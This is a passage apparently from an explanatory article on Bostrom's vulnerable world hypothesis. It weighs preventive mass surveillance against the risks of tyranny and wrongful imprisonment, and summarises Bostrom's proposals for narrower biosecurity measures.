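The objection is especially strong because Bostrom's threshold includes disasters from which humanity could recover. Suppose surveillance would cut the chance of civilizational devastation from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, but would create a 2 per cent chance of permanent tyranny. If only one devastation in ten were permanent, surveillance would remove 0.9 percentage points of existential risk and add 2 points. It would prevent a great deal of death and suffering, but increase existential risk overall. If the chance of devastation were higher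 or the chance of tyranny lower, surveillance could reduce existential risk overall.

Surveillance would also lead to mistakes. Bostrom suggests that after attackers had destroyed a few cities, the public might agree to imprison a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. To meet even that standard with 7,700 plotters among 7.7 billion people, the police would have to catch every plotter and wrongly suspect no more than one innocent person in 10,000. At that rate they would imprison 770,000 innocent people, and at one in 1,000 they would imprison 7.7 million. Such treatment might create new enemies of society, as Ćirković fears.

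Waiting until a danger appears would avoid these drawbacks for now, but Bostrom doubts there would be enough time. A surveillance system would take years to build, while people could learn to misuse a dangerous discovery within days of a scientist publishing it. International agreements can take decades. Even under the threat of nuclear war, the superpowers managed only limited disarmament during the Cold War, although getting rid of most of their weapons could have saved them more than $10 trillion.

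Governments could build the system in advance without using it fully. Bostrom quotes the writer Julian Sanchez, who warns that such a system would be hard to dismantle and too useful to anyone who wanted to abuse it. Bostrom calls it "turnkey totalitarianism". He suggests requiring several independent groups to approve any use and showing officials only the information they need, but he leaves open how well such safeguards would work in practice. He also argues that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a worse one built in a panic.

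Bostrom says his argument gives one reason for stronger policing and global governance, and that the strength of this reason depends on how likely the vulnerable world hypothesis is to be true. He does not conclude that governments should build the Panopticon or a world state. He says almost nothing about the drawbacks of such measures, which he regards as already well known, and does not judge whether the benefits outweigh them. His argument also supports only some kinds of power. Police would need to prevent acts that almost everyone condemns, such as destroying a city, but not to enforce unpopular laws. A global institution would need to prevent devastating wars and the worst environmental disasters, but could leave states to disagree about most other things.

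In practice, he suggests starting with much smaller measures in the areas where black balls seem most likely. Governments could track dangerous biological materials, check the backgrounds of workers in certain laboratories, require suppliers to know their customers, and protect whistleblowers. These measures would carry far less risk of tyranny than universal surveillance, but they would not stop an attacker who could make a weapon from household materials.
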